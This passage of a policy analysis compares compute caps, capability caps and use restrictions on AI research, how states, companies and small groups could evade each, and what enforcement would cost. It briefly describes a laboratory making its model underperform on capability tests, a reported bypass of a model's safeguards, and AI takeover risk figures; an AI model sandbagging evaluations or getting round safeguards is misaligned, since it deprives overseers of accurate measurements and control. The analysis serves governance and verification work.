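Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, research would slow over time if the supply of compute were frozen. But the rate has been rising, and once it passed 15%, a freeze would no longer stop the acceleration.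 That is a reason to impose a compute cap early, though both percentages come from what the group calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### Capping the model instead

How much a capability cap would slow research depends on what it measures. Pachocki proposes that laboratories agree on shared limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but he cautions that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

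Models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Anthropic worries that a limit on loss would push laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. While waiting for the limit to rise, laboratories could also develop better training methods to use once it does.

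In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. He studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on loss could at most about halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, and companies would put more effort into methods the cap doesn't restrict, so the real effect might be smaller.

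A cap on measured research ability would cover reinforcement learning too. If the tests worked, it would stop agents from becoming better researchers, but it would not limit their number. In the formula, L could keep rising as the laboratory bought chips and made inference more efficient. With σ = 0.5, the extra agents would add little because they would soon run short of compute for experiments. Research could still accelerate a great deal if σ = 2, even with every agent below the cap.

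### An allocation rule against an older-models rule

The AI Futures Project has used its own model of AI progress to compare its 70/25 allocation rule with its nine-month wait before an AI model may help with AI research. The project found that the allocation rule slows progress more at lower levels of capability and the wait slows it more at higher levels.

The comparison assumes that the allocation rule begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. Members of the group give median forecasts for that point between 2027 and 2030. The rule is then assumed to leave companies the equivalent of 10% of their compute for capability work, counting the gains from safety research. Progress without any rule is modelled using the median parameters of either Daniel or Eli, two members of the group who both expect progress to speed up sharply once AI does the research.

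A simpler example with invented numbers shows why the rules differ. Suppose three equal steps in capability take 12 months, 6 months and 1 month at full speed. An allocation rule makes each step take three times as long. The older-models rule makes researchers wait nine months before they can use the models that each step requires.

| Step in capability | Full speed | Allocation rule | Older-models rule |
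|---|---|---|---|
| From low to medium | 12 months | 36 months | 21 months |
| From medium to high | 6 months | 18 months | 15 months |
| From high to very high | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months |

The allocation rule multiplies the length of each period, so it adds the most time where progress was already slow. The older-models rule adds about the same time to each step, which matters most where progress was fast. In practice, this added time would be somewhat less than nine months, because researchers could keep working with their older models.

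This ordering seems more reliable than any estimate in months because it follows from how the rules work. But it holds only if progress accelerates. If each step took 12 months at full speed, the allocation rule would add more time at every level.

The AI Futures Project would rather the delay came late, when it thinks the danger is greatest and more capable AI could make better use of the time, for instance by helping with alignment research. It also sees some value in an early delay, because a company with poor security that spends longer at a low level of capability has less for its rivals to steal.

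Some of the delay might not last. The group warns that under an international agreement, countries could build up a lot of compute that they weren't using to improve capabilities. If the agreement collapsed, they could put all of it into research at once, and progress might be very fast. Allocation rules and limits on AI use carry this risk because they allow the stock of chips to keep growing. A cap on the total number of chips would leave much less compute to redirect.

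## How could each limit be evaded?

How much any limit delays research depends on how well people obey it. Scher describes three kinds of actor who might disobey. A state could run a secret programme in data centres that inspectors don't know about. A company that has declared itself to inspectors could still break the rules, though most such companies generally obey the law. A few academics or enthusiasts could continue the research on whatever hardware they can afford.

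### A state with a secret programme

A state with enough covert compute can evade all three limits at once. Testers can't score a model they don't know about, auditors can't read what its agents write, and inspectors can't count the hidden chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on AI research.

A use restriction would probably be the easiest limit for such a state to evade, because running agents takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model. If the state had a copy of Model B, the imagined laboratory's new model, it could run research agents in a small hidden facility. It would have to build or steal a more capable model to break a capability cap.

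Model theft is a serious possibility. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report which found that attackers could steal models from today's top AI data centres, and probably from those under construction. Scher also doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced state. The thieves might leave signs in access logs or network traffic, but the company can't see what the stolen copy does afterwards because it runs on someone else's chips.

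Stolen models matter more as AI gets better at research. A secret programme has so far needed people who can do frontier AI research, and Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them worldwide. Intelligence agencies can keep track of a group that small. They might notice if twenty of them stopped publishing and moved to the same town, and any of the twenty might talk. Once AI can do the research, the programme needs little more than chips and a model.

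The law would also deter less research if AI models did the work. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort people put into frontier AI research to 1–10% of its former level, partly because researchers would fear prison and investors would withdraw. The threat of prison would not deter copies of a model, and the few people running them for a government would have its protection.

Chips are harder to copy than models, but they can still be smuggled. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

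Epoch AI worked out the figure in two ways. It added up the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each was likely to handle. The results were reasonably close, at about 530,000 and 700,000. But the first method assumes that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and Epoch AI thinks the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, and possibly several times that many.

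Some of the evidence comes from trade and procurement records. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Military buyers left records too. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese procurement records and found a network of 374 companies and institutions. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used similar records to identify three routes to Chinese users, including direct purchase by universities. However, investigators often find such records long after the chips have arrived, and people running a secret programme would try not to create them.

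Smuggling might be much harder under a treaty. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese government has had little reason to stop it. If both countries signed an agreement, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this to work because so few companies are involved. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the memory those chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. Tracking new chips would not, however, account for those that already exist when the agreement begins.

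Hiding those chips also means hiding their electricity supply and cooling. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Some naval reactors produce that much, so a state might be able to generate the power secretly. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Performance per watt is improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continues, a 10-megawatt building could hold the equivalent of about 105,000 H100s in five years.

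A state could also hide its chips in more unusual places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but the cost would make sense only if concealment mattered more than anything else. Other countries might well notice the construction, and underwater microphones could help find the finished site. Underground sites would be much easier to maintain, so they seem a more realistic worry.

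### How many chips could stay hidden?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that most of the chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as a power station produces. Inspectors could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander helped write the group's plan, but the post gives only his own opinions.

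Outsiders working from public information have done much worse. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million (78%) of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. It located the buildings that hold only 15%, though it looked only for large ones. Of the 4.5 million chips it couldn't trace to a company, it attributed 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. These figures show how much work remains, but they don't refute the 98.5% estimate, because two governments that could demand records would surely do better.

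The total number of chips is also uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a correction of about a million H100-equivalents, or around 5%, to its count of the world's chips. Epoch AI had failed to subtract the cloud company Oracle's chips from a category for other owners. The error was more than three times as large as the share that the AI Futures Project expects to stay hidden. Inspectors who don't know the total to within 5% can't establish that they have found 98.5% of it, so they would need production records from the factories.

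Even a small hidden share could be a lot of compute. If the 20.2 million chips are counted as H100-equivalents, a hidden 1.5% would be about 303,000. The stock has grown since that count, so the figure would be higher today. Alexander also applies the 98.5% to China's chips alone. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1.5% of those is only about 30,000.

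The number of AI researchers that such a stock could run depends on the model. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. Suppose a stolen model has 500 billion active parameters, so that each token takes 10^12 FLOP. If a chip runs the model at a tenth of the H100's peak speed, it performs 10^14 FLOP a second and writes 100 tokens a second. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second then needs half a chip.

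The time for a training run is

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves. The table assumes a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2025, on chips that work at half of 10^15 FLOP a second.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Agents, if half the chips run them | Training time, if all the chips take part |
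|---|---|---|
| 303,000 (1.5% of the world's) | 303,000 | 38 days |
| 30,000 (1.5% of China's) | 30,000 | about 13 months |
| 16 | 16 | about 2,000 years |

The agent numbers are very rough. A model ten times as large would cut them to a tenth, and the agents might soon run short of chips for experiments. Still, 303,000 agents working day and night would far outnumber the people who can do frontier AI research today.

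These training times are probably underestimates. To keep every site below 10,000 H100-equivalents, the state would have to divide the 303,000 among at least 31 sites, and slow connections between them would delay training. Frontier training runs are also getting larger. At the same utilisation, a run of 10^28 FLOP would take about two years on 303,000 chips.

The AI Futures Project is not very worried about a secret programme of this kind. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the group says that such a programme would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had before the deal. The group estimates a chance of around 10% that it would reach AI at the level of the top human experts, undetected, before 2040.

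One reader of *AI 2040* could not see why a secret project would need more than ten years to do what an open race would have done in one. The group replied that compute drives progress, and that this branch of its scenario gives the secret project about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents. Another reader, who is less worried than the group, thinks spies would be more than 70% likely to find such a project, at least in a world where the great powers feared AI enough to destroy their own chip factories.

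These people mostly disagree about what the hidden chips could achieve, not how many there would be. If the danger comes from having much better AI than everyone else, a project with a thirtieth of the leading laboratories' compute is a modest threat. But if today's largest training runs plus a few better algorithms would be enough for dangerous AI, 303,000 hidden chips are worrying however many the rest of the world has.

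### A declared company under inspection

The imagined laboratory could not easily hide a data centre from inspectors who already visit it. A restriction on research use would probably be the easiest limit to evade, because the laboratory could describe research as something else. For example, it could describe a search for better training data as work to make the assistant's answers smoother, and some of its staff might believe that description.

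A reader of *AI 2040* imagines how this could happen under the group's plan. An Indian company publishes a paper on a dataset that makes its AI more pleasant to use, and a lenient regulator approves it. Academics notice that the model seems smarter, though standard benchmarks don't show it, and that the paper leaves out details they would need to repeat the work. By the time American regulators raise the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the method. Nobody thinks the issue is worth a diplomatic crisis, so everyone keeps using the method. The reader doubts that this kind of regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

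The story is fiction, but it seems a realistic account of how a use restriction could fail without anyone clearly breaking it. The evidence would be in the company's code and experiment logs, and in a model that had improved more than the company's declared work could explain. Implausible declarations can also be a sign, and Baker and colleagues give the example of a large AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

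The laboratory could also move the research to an affiliate, or to a country outside the agreement, and buy back the results. It wouldn't have to ship chips there, because researchers can rent them over the internet. USCC's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a report by a commission that advises the US Congress, warns that cloud services let advanced compute located abroad "leak" into China. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimate because US rules generally permit them. Inspectors could trace an affiliate through payments, contracts and transferred staff if the agreement applied to anyone the company controls or pays for research, and if cloud providers had to identify their customers.

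The laboratory could evade a capability cap by making its model underperform on tests or by adding ability after the model had passed. Further training changes the model's parameters and therefore its hash, so inspectors could detect it on monitored chips and order a new test. Inspectors would miss better scaffolding this way, because it leaves the hash unchanged. Publishing research could make it easier to add ability after testing. Another reader of *AI 2040* objects that the group's plan assumes nobody will be able to use newly published methods to upgrade models already downloaded.

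Distillation is another way round a capability cap. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate the answers. The developer gets some of the benefit of the other company's research without repeating it, and the training run can be much smaller. The strong model's owner may notice an unusual volume of systematic questions, though they may come from many accounts. IFP wants several US agencies to help companies resist distillation. Distillation seems less dangerous under a cap that works, because there would be no legal model above the cap to imitate. It would mainly help weaker developers catch up and spread abilities that the cap came too late to prevent.

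Under a compute cap, the laboratory would find it hard to hide extra chips but could legally make better use of the ones it had. China's response to export controls is a partial precedent. Reddie (2024) describes how Tencent used software and modelling techniques to get more out of less capable hardware when building its Hunyuan-Large model. The only sign would be a model better than its compute would suggest. The best answer is probably to lower the cap as algorithms improve, though companies would then lose chips because of their own discoveries.

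The laboratory could also spread a training run over many small sites, each below the monitoring threshold. Baker and colleagues list the growing success of such training as a challenge for inspectors. The sites would still have to exchange data, and someone would have to buy the chips. Setting the limit per owner instead of per building would remove much of the advantage, provided inspectors could identify the real owner.

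### A small group with modest hardware

A capability cap is the easiest limit for a small group to evade. If a developer has released a powerful model's parameters, the group can download them, and a later ban won't remove the copy. The group could also fine-tune the model to do better research. Nothing it does after the download has to leave a trace. The only reliable countermeasure is to stop developers from releasing such models, which would also restrict much harmless work.

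A use restriction would hardly be more effective, because nobody monitors what people do with their own machines. A compute cap probably wouldn't apply to the group. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would leave chip clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored.

The table shows why that might be acceptable. Sixteen H100s would need about 2,000 years for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A faster number format might halve that time, but the chips would still wear out long before the run finished. They could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the size, in about four years.

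However, the same machines could run a few agents and test small ideas. About half the innovations in Barnett's list needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Scher expects rogue researchers to make slow progress, or to succeed through an entirely new approach if they succeed at all. Some would publish their results, which would help inspectors find them but also give the discovery to every state and company with enough chips to use it.

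Small groups become more dangerous as chips and algorithms improve. Alexander warns that once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, agreements that don't rely on trust will be impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that as violations require less compute, inspectors lose the ability to find hidden sites sooner than the ability to monitor known sites or track new chips.

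### Stockpiling before an agreement and restarting after it

Everyone involved can prepare for a limit while it is being negotiated. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes orders by three Chinese companies for more than 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, at a time when the United States still allowed their export. Those orders would have more than doubled China's stock of the H20. Buying on that scale just before a compute cap would increase a country's allowance if the allowance were based on the chips it owned on the day of signing. A state could also divert chips before anyone began to count them, which is the kind of cheating the AI Futures Project tries to model. Basing the allowance on an earlier date would remove the incentive to stockpile chips before signing, but not the incentive to divert them.

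Companies could also stockpile things other than chips before a limit takes effect. A laboratory might hurry to finish a stronger model before a capability cap, or have its agents write years' worth of training data and research plans before a use restriction. Inspectors could see a surge in chip orders from sales records, but research plans are far easier to hide.

The end of an agreement could be more dangerous than cheating on it. The AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 50% chance that its proposed deal would collapse or seriously weaken by about 2040. Its plan would let countries build up chips in the meantime, and Davidson calls these chips "dry tinder".

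The group's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side could destroy the chips that the other had added since the deal. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* mentions kill switches that the rival would control. Another version would put data centres where the rival could bomb them. If either side left the agreement, both would lose their new chips and go back to roughly the number they had at the start, so neither could gain much by leaving. The idea resembles an earlier proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states deter one another from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage any project that tries.

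This seems better than leaving the chips in place, but it wouldn't restore the starting position. Both sides would keep the algorithms and models they had developed during the deal. Hidden chips would have no kill switch, so a cheating government's share of the world's compute would rise just as the race resumed. Each government would also have to accept that a rival could wreck a large part of its economy, perhaps by mistake. And in a crisis, a government that expected to lose its chips anyway might decide to destroy the other side's first.

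The reader of *AI 2040* who distrusts regulation of algorithms makes a more drastic proposal. Governments would destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories depend on, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. If the agreement then failed, he expects that rebuilding the industry and training frontier AI would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate again. He trusts governments to control physical objects, such as chips, factories and machines, more than he trusts them to control ideas.

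The AI Futures Project thinks this might be as good as its own plan, but objects that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter more if everyone else had given theirs up. The secret project might make its algorithms ten or a hundred times as efficient while the rest of the world made no progress. The reader answers that most chips probably fail after about five years of use, so the secret project would run out of them unless it could make more.

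The time a restart would take is also uncertain. According to news reports, former ASML engineers in China completed a prototype of the most advanced type of lithography machine in 2025, and the government wants it to produce working chips by 2028. A country that kept such a team together could probably restart well before one that had dispersed its experts.

| Route | Limit affected | Trace left | Best countermeasure |
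|---|---|---|---|
| Secret data centre | All three | Construction, electricity use, heat, staff | Intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections |
| Smuggled or undeclared chips | All three, compute caps most directly | Gaps between sales, customs and site records | Tracking every chip from the factory |
| Stolen model | Capability cap, use restriction | Access logs, network traffic | Stronger security and slow outgoing connections |
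| Openly released model | Capability cap, use restriction | None after the download | Tests before release |
| Distillation | Capability cap | Large volumes of systematic questions | Customer checks, and tests of the new model |
| Ability added after approval | Capability cap | A changed hash after retraining, none after better scaffolding | Regular retesting with a safety margin |
| Research described as product work | Use restriction | Code, experiment logs, unexplained gains | Auditors inside the company |
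| Research moved to an affiliate or abroad | Use restriction, research compute limits | Payments, contracts, cloud accounts | Rules that follow ownership and funding |
| Training spread over many sites | Compute cap | Purchases, traffic between sites | Limits for each owner, not each site |
| Better algorithms | Compute cap | Models better than their compute suggests | A cap that falls as efficiency rises |
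| Stockpiling before the agreement | All three | A surge in orders for chips, little for data or plans | Allowances based on an earlier date |
| Restart after collapse | All three | Open withdrawal, chips moved to research | A smaller stock of chips, or kill switches |

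## What would each limit cost to enforce, and who would bear the cost?

Every countermeasure to evasion needs people to carry it out, whether they retest models, read logs or track chips from the factory. The cost depends largely on how many things inspectors have to watch, which differs greatly between the limits.

### What inspectors would have to watch

A capability cap involves few companies. IFP lists seven leading American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, SSI and Thinking Machines. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the think tank Center for American Progress, adds Nvidia and Microsoft, and names DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. That makes roughly a dozen developers, but inspectors would have many more versions to test, because a model can gain ability after it has passed a test. If twelve developers each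 finished four models a year and updated each one ten times, there would be 480 updated versions to test, more than one a day.

Under a use restriction, inspectors have to watch people and agents at work. The notes to MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. A broader rule could also cover the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, the million or so who work at relevant hardware companies, and the millions more who have basic technical knowledge of AI.

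For a compute limit, any count of the large data centres to be monitored is a rough estimate. If the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's figures were all in sites of 100,000, there would be about 200 sites, and if they were in sites of 10,000, there would be about 2,000. The smallest groups of chips would take the most work to monitor. If 5% of the chips were in groups of 17 to 100, where 17 is the smallest group that MIRI's draft would monitor, inspectors would have between 10,000 and 60,000 extra places to visit.

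| Limit | What inspectors watch | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| Capability cap | Frontier developers and each version of their models | A dozen developers, hundreds of versions a year |
| Use restriction | Researchers, agents and their daily work | 5,000 staff at the top companies, perhaps tens of thousands of researchers in all, and millions of requests a day |
| Compute limit | Chips and buildings | 20 million chips, in hundreds or thousands of large sites |

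### Staff, money and preparation

Nuclear inspectors already cover a similar number of sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says it carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. Its *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets aside €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, out of a regular budget of €442.1 million. The verification budget works out at about €130,000 per facility. At that rate, inspecting 200 data centres would cost €26 million a year and inspecting 2,000 would cost €264 million. This comparison understates the cost for data centres, because nuclear inspectors use methods refined over decades, while an AI inspectorate would first have to develop and install much of its equipment.

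The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, is smaller. It approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, and planned 210 inspections of the chemical industry (OPCW, 2025).

For the United States alone, IFP proposes at least $84 million a year and 184 staff for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or about $457,000 per staff member. IFP expects that managing a real response to automated research would take substantially more. One year's budget would buy at most 28 racks of the newest AI hardware, which cost more than $3 million each.

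A capability cap would probably need the fewest staff. METR's study of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks. Repeating it every quarter at twelve developers would occupy about 30 people full-time. They would have to be unusually skilled, though, and would need a lot of compute to bring out a model's full ability.

A use restriction would need many more people. In the earlier example of classifiers that wrongly flag 0.1% of permitted requests, one laboratory kept 21 auditors busy. Twelve such laboratories would need about 255 on duty every day, more than the entire staff IFP proposes for the Center. At the same cost per person, they would cost about $116 million a year. A compute limit would need far more equipment than a use restriction, but fewer people if it covered only large sites. IFP estimates that a single cluster for developing the equipment could cost tens of millions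 of dollars.

None of these sums is large next to what AI companies spend on chips. Expertise is scarcer than money, since barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. A government could hire 255 auditors within months, but too few people already know how to catch a laboratory that is trying to deceive its auditors.

Preparation time also varies. The temporary pause described by the AI Futures Project would need almost no preparation within the United States. Setting shares of compute, or requiring older models for research, would take longer because auditors would have to be in place. An international version of any rule would take longer still, since the United States and China would have to agree on the auditors. Chip counts and interviews with researchers could start early. Scher considers the interviews straightforward to set up.

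Governments would also have to keep paying. The OPCW's budget decision calls on 32 member states to pay what they owe. The nuclear agency was in worse trouble in June 2026. EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a statement on behalf of the European Union, says that the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August and that more than half its members had not yet paid. An AI inspectorate funded the same way could run out of money during an investigation, perhaps because the country being investigated had withheld its dues. A fee on each new AI chip would be harder to withhold and would charge the companies that create the need for inspection.

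### Exposed secrets

*Verification for International AI Governance* describes a trade-off between transparency and security, because the openness that proves a state's compliance may also make the state less secure. What a state exposes depends on which limit is being enforced.

A use restriction exposes the most confidential information. Auditors would see prompts, code, failed experiments and research plans, from which a competitor could learn how to build the laboratory's next model. If the laboratory also worked for an army or an intelligence agency, the logs could contain state secrets. A capability cap exposes less about methods, but if inspectors hold a model's parameters for a thorough test, someone could steal the whole model in one theft. A simple chip count exposes the least, though governments may still hesitate to give a rival a list of their largest data centres and the power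 lines that feed them.

Sealed rooms and AI inspectors could reduce the exposure of secrets under any of the limits. Until they work, companies would bear most of the harm from that exposure, and those with the most valuable secrets would lose the most.

### Surveillance of researchers

Scher's list of possible checks includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secured workplaces without personal phones, lie detectors, sting operations and international search warrants. Scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that badly run checks could leak secrets.

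Cost would do little to stop a government that wanted to watch scientists for reasons other than enforcement, and a treaty would give it an excuse. If each person had a two-hour interview once a year, six full-time interviewers could cover the 5,000 staff of the top companies, and about 1,200 could cover a million hardware workers.

A use restriction is the most intrusive of the three limits, because inspectors have to find out who did the work and how. Scher points out that monitoring AI agents raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But a strict rule would lead companies to hire people for work that agents now do, so inspectors would have more people to monitor. A capability cap mainly affects the staff who train and test models. A compute cap could leave most researchers alone, unless governments also used interviews and surveillance to look for hidden chips.

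### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how much power it had over individual models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every foreign national, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

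*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the likely legal basis. Export control law lets the department require a company to get a licence by sending it a letter, without first consulting the public. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time it had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

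The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that the company had seen a demonstration of only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. But the government reportedly had no plans to control those models. It was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order.

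The government eased the restrictions on 26 June by letting selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted them on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on public sale the next day. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the reversals hurt foreign cyber defenders and investors, among others. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected foreign customers to find it harder to commit to American AI if the US government could turn it off.

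The order may have been justified. Even the Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that another government might have done the same. And if the danger had been as grave as Sacks said, a slow public procedure could have been disastrous. But the government published no standard that the models had failed, so outsiders could not tell whether it was acting on evidence or retaliating. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government also completed a "voluntary framework" for releasing frontier models, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that it was still unpublished, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

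The Center for American Progress warns that a government could exploit this secrecy, for example by giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or by holding back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The order concerned access and hacking, not AI research, but a capability cap would require similar decisions about whether a particular model is too capable. That makes it the limit most open to favouritism between companies, unless the tests, the threshold and a right of appeal are public.

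### A uniform rule against an assessor's judgement

The AI Futures Project sees resistance to favouritism as a main advantage of compute rules. It compares them with a rule under which outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the estimate must stay below a limit such as 1% a month. If an assessor who believes the risk is 0.9% reports 1.1% under political pressure, the company has broken the rule, and nobody can prove that the estimate was biased. Companies would also press assessors for lower estimates. Under a compute rule, if a company may use 5% of its chips for capability work and uses 8%, its records can show the violation. A corrupt official could still ignore it, but would be easier to catch.

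A capability cap falls between the two. It relies on a numerical score, but someone has to choose the tests, how much effort to put into them and the score that triggers a ban. In the earlier example with uncertain scores, moving the trigger by ten points cut the number of legal models wrongly banned from 25 to 1.

A government could use a compute rule to punish a company it disliked, although the group says it could not. A requirement to use 70% of compute for customers would be easy for a company with a popular product to meet, but ruinous for a laboratory with nothing to sell yet. A government could choose the percentage with that in mind. It could also grant exemptions, and the letters that blocked chip sales to China show that control over chips can be discretionary too. Still, publishing the percentage leaves less room for abuse than relying on an unpublished judgement.

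A stronger objection is that a uniform rule also stops harmless work. If every owner had to give up half its chips, a hospital network would lose as large a share as a frontier laboratory. If hospitals were exempt, an official would have to decide who counts as a hospital, and laboratories would soon open medical divisions to qualify. Tailoring a compute cap to spare harmless work therefore makes it depend more on official judgement, which the cap was meant to avoid. Applying an allocation rule only to the dozen frontier developers seems a better compromise, since other owners could keep all their chips.

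A total compute cap would therefore stop more useful work by mistake than the other limits would. A capability cap could also keep better general models from doctors and programmers, because it is so hard to remove research ability from those models. Mistakes under a use restriction would mostly cause delays. A wrongly flagged request might wait for an auditor, but the hospital would keep its chips and its model.

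### Lost benefits

Some opponents would reject all three limits because slower AI research means slower progress in everything AI can improve. IFP mentions economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. A delay can harm people with no connection to AI companies, including patients who die before a treatment arrives.

The case can be put as a simple calculation. If a limit delays benefits that would save B lives a year by D years, and a catastrophe would kill N people, the limit saves more lives than it costs only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than

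B × D / N

Suppose faster AI would save a million lives a year, a limit would delay it by two years, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. To save more lives than it loses on average, the limit would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.025 percentage points, or one chance in 4,000. With 10 million lives a year and a five-year delay, it would have to lower the risk by more than about 0.6 points.

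These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out lost income and future generations, but it shows that the disagreement is about how much a limit would reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project uses an example in which regulation lowers the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%, which would outweigh almost any delay. Someone who values the cures just as highly, but thinks the risk is tiny or that a limit would let a secret programme take the lead, can reach the opposite conclusion. The opponents' case is therefore strongest against a limit that is easy to evade, because everyone would bear the delay and gain little safety.

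IFP replies that overall innovation need not slow if companies move the freed chips and staff to customers and to specialised tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. If the imagined laboratory now used 40,000 of its 100,000 chips for customers, a 70% rule would raise that to 70,000, a 75% increase. Hospitals and small companies might get cheaper access. IFP also warns that if governments prepare nothing and a serious accident follows, voters may demand a much blunter measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

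This reply works for an allocation rule. It works partly for a capability cap or a use restriction, which could free chips but wouldn't require companies to use them for customers. It fails for a total compute cap, which takes chips away instead of moving them to other uses. Even under an allocation rule, customers may not want all the extra capacity, and prices could fall so far that companies stop buying chips. Existing models also have limited abilities, so a treatment that only a more capable model could discover would still have to wait.

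## What does arms control show about limiting quality and limiting quantity?

Arms control treaties use quantitative and qualitative limits. A quantitative limit caps the amount of something, such as missiles, centrifuges or tons of warship. A qualitative limit forbids a type of weapon or a level of performance, however few examples a country owns. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, treats Cold War ceilings on nuclear missiles as quantitative and the Chemical Weapons Convention as qualitative.

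A compute cap is a quantitative limit and a capability cap is a qualitative one. *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments* (Dudzinsky and Digby, 1976) describes the strictest qualitative limit as a ban on developing, testing, producing or deploying any weapon in an agreed performance category. A capability cap is more or less the same ban applied to AI models.

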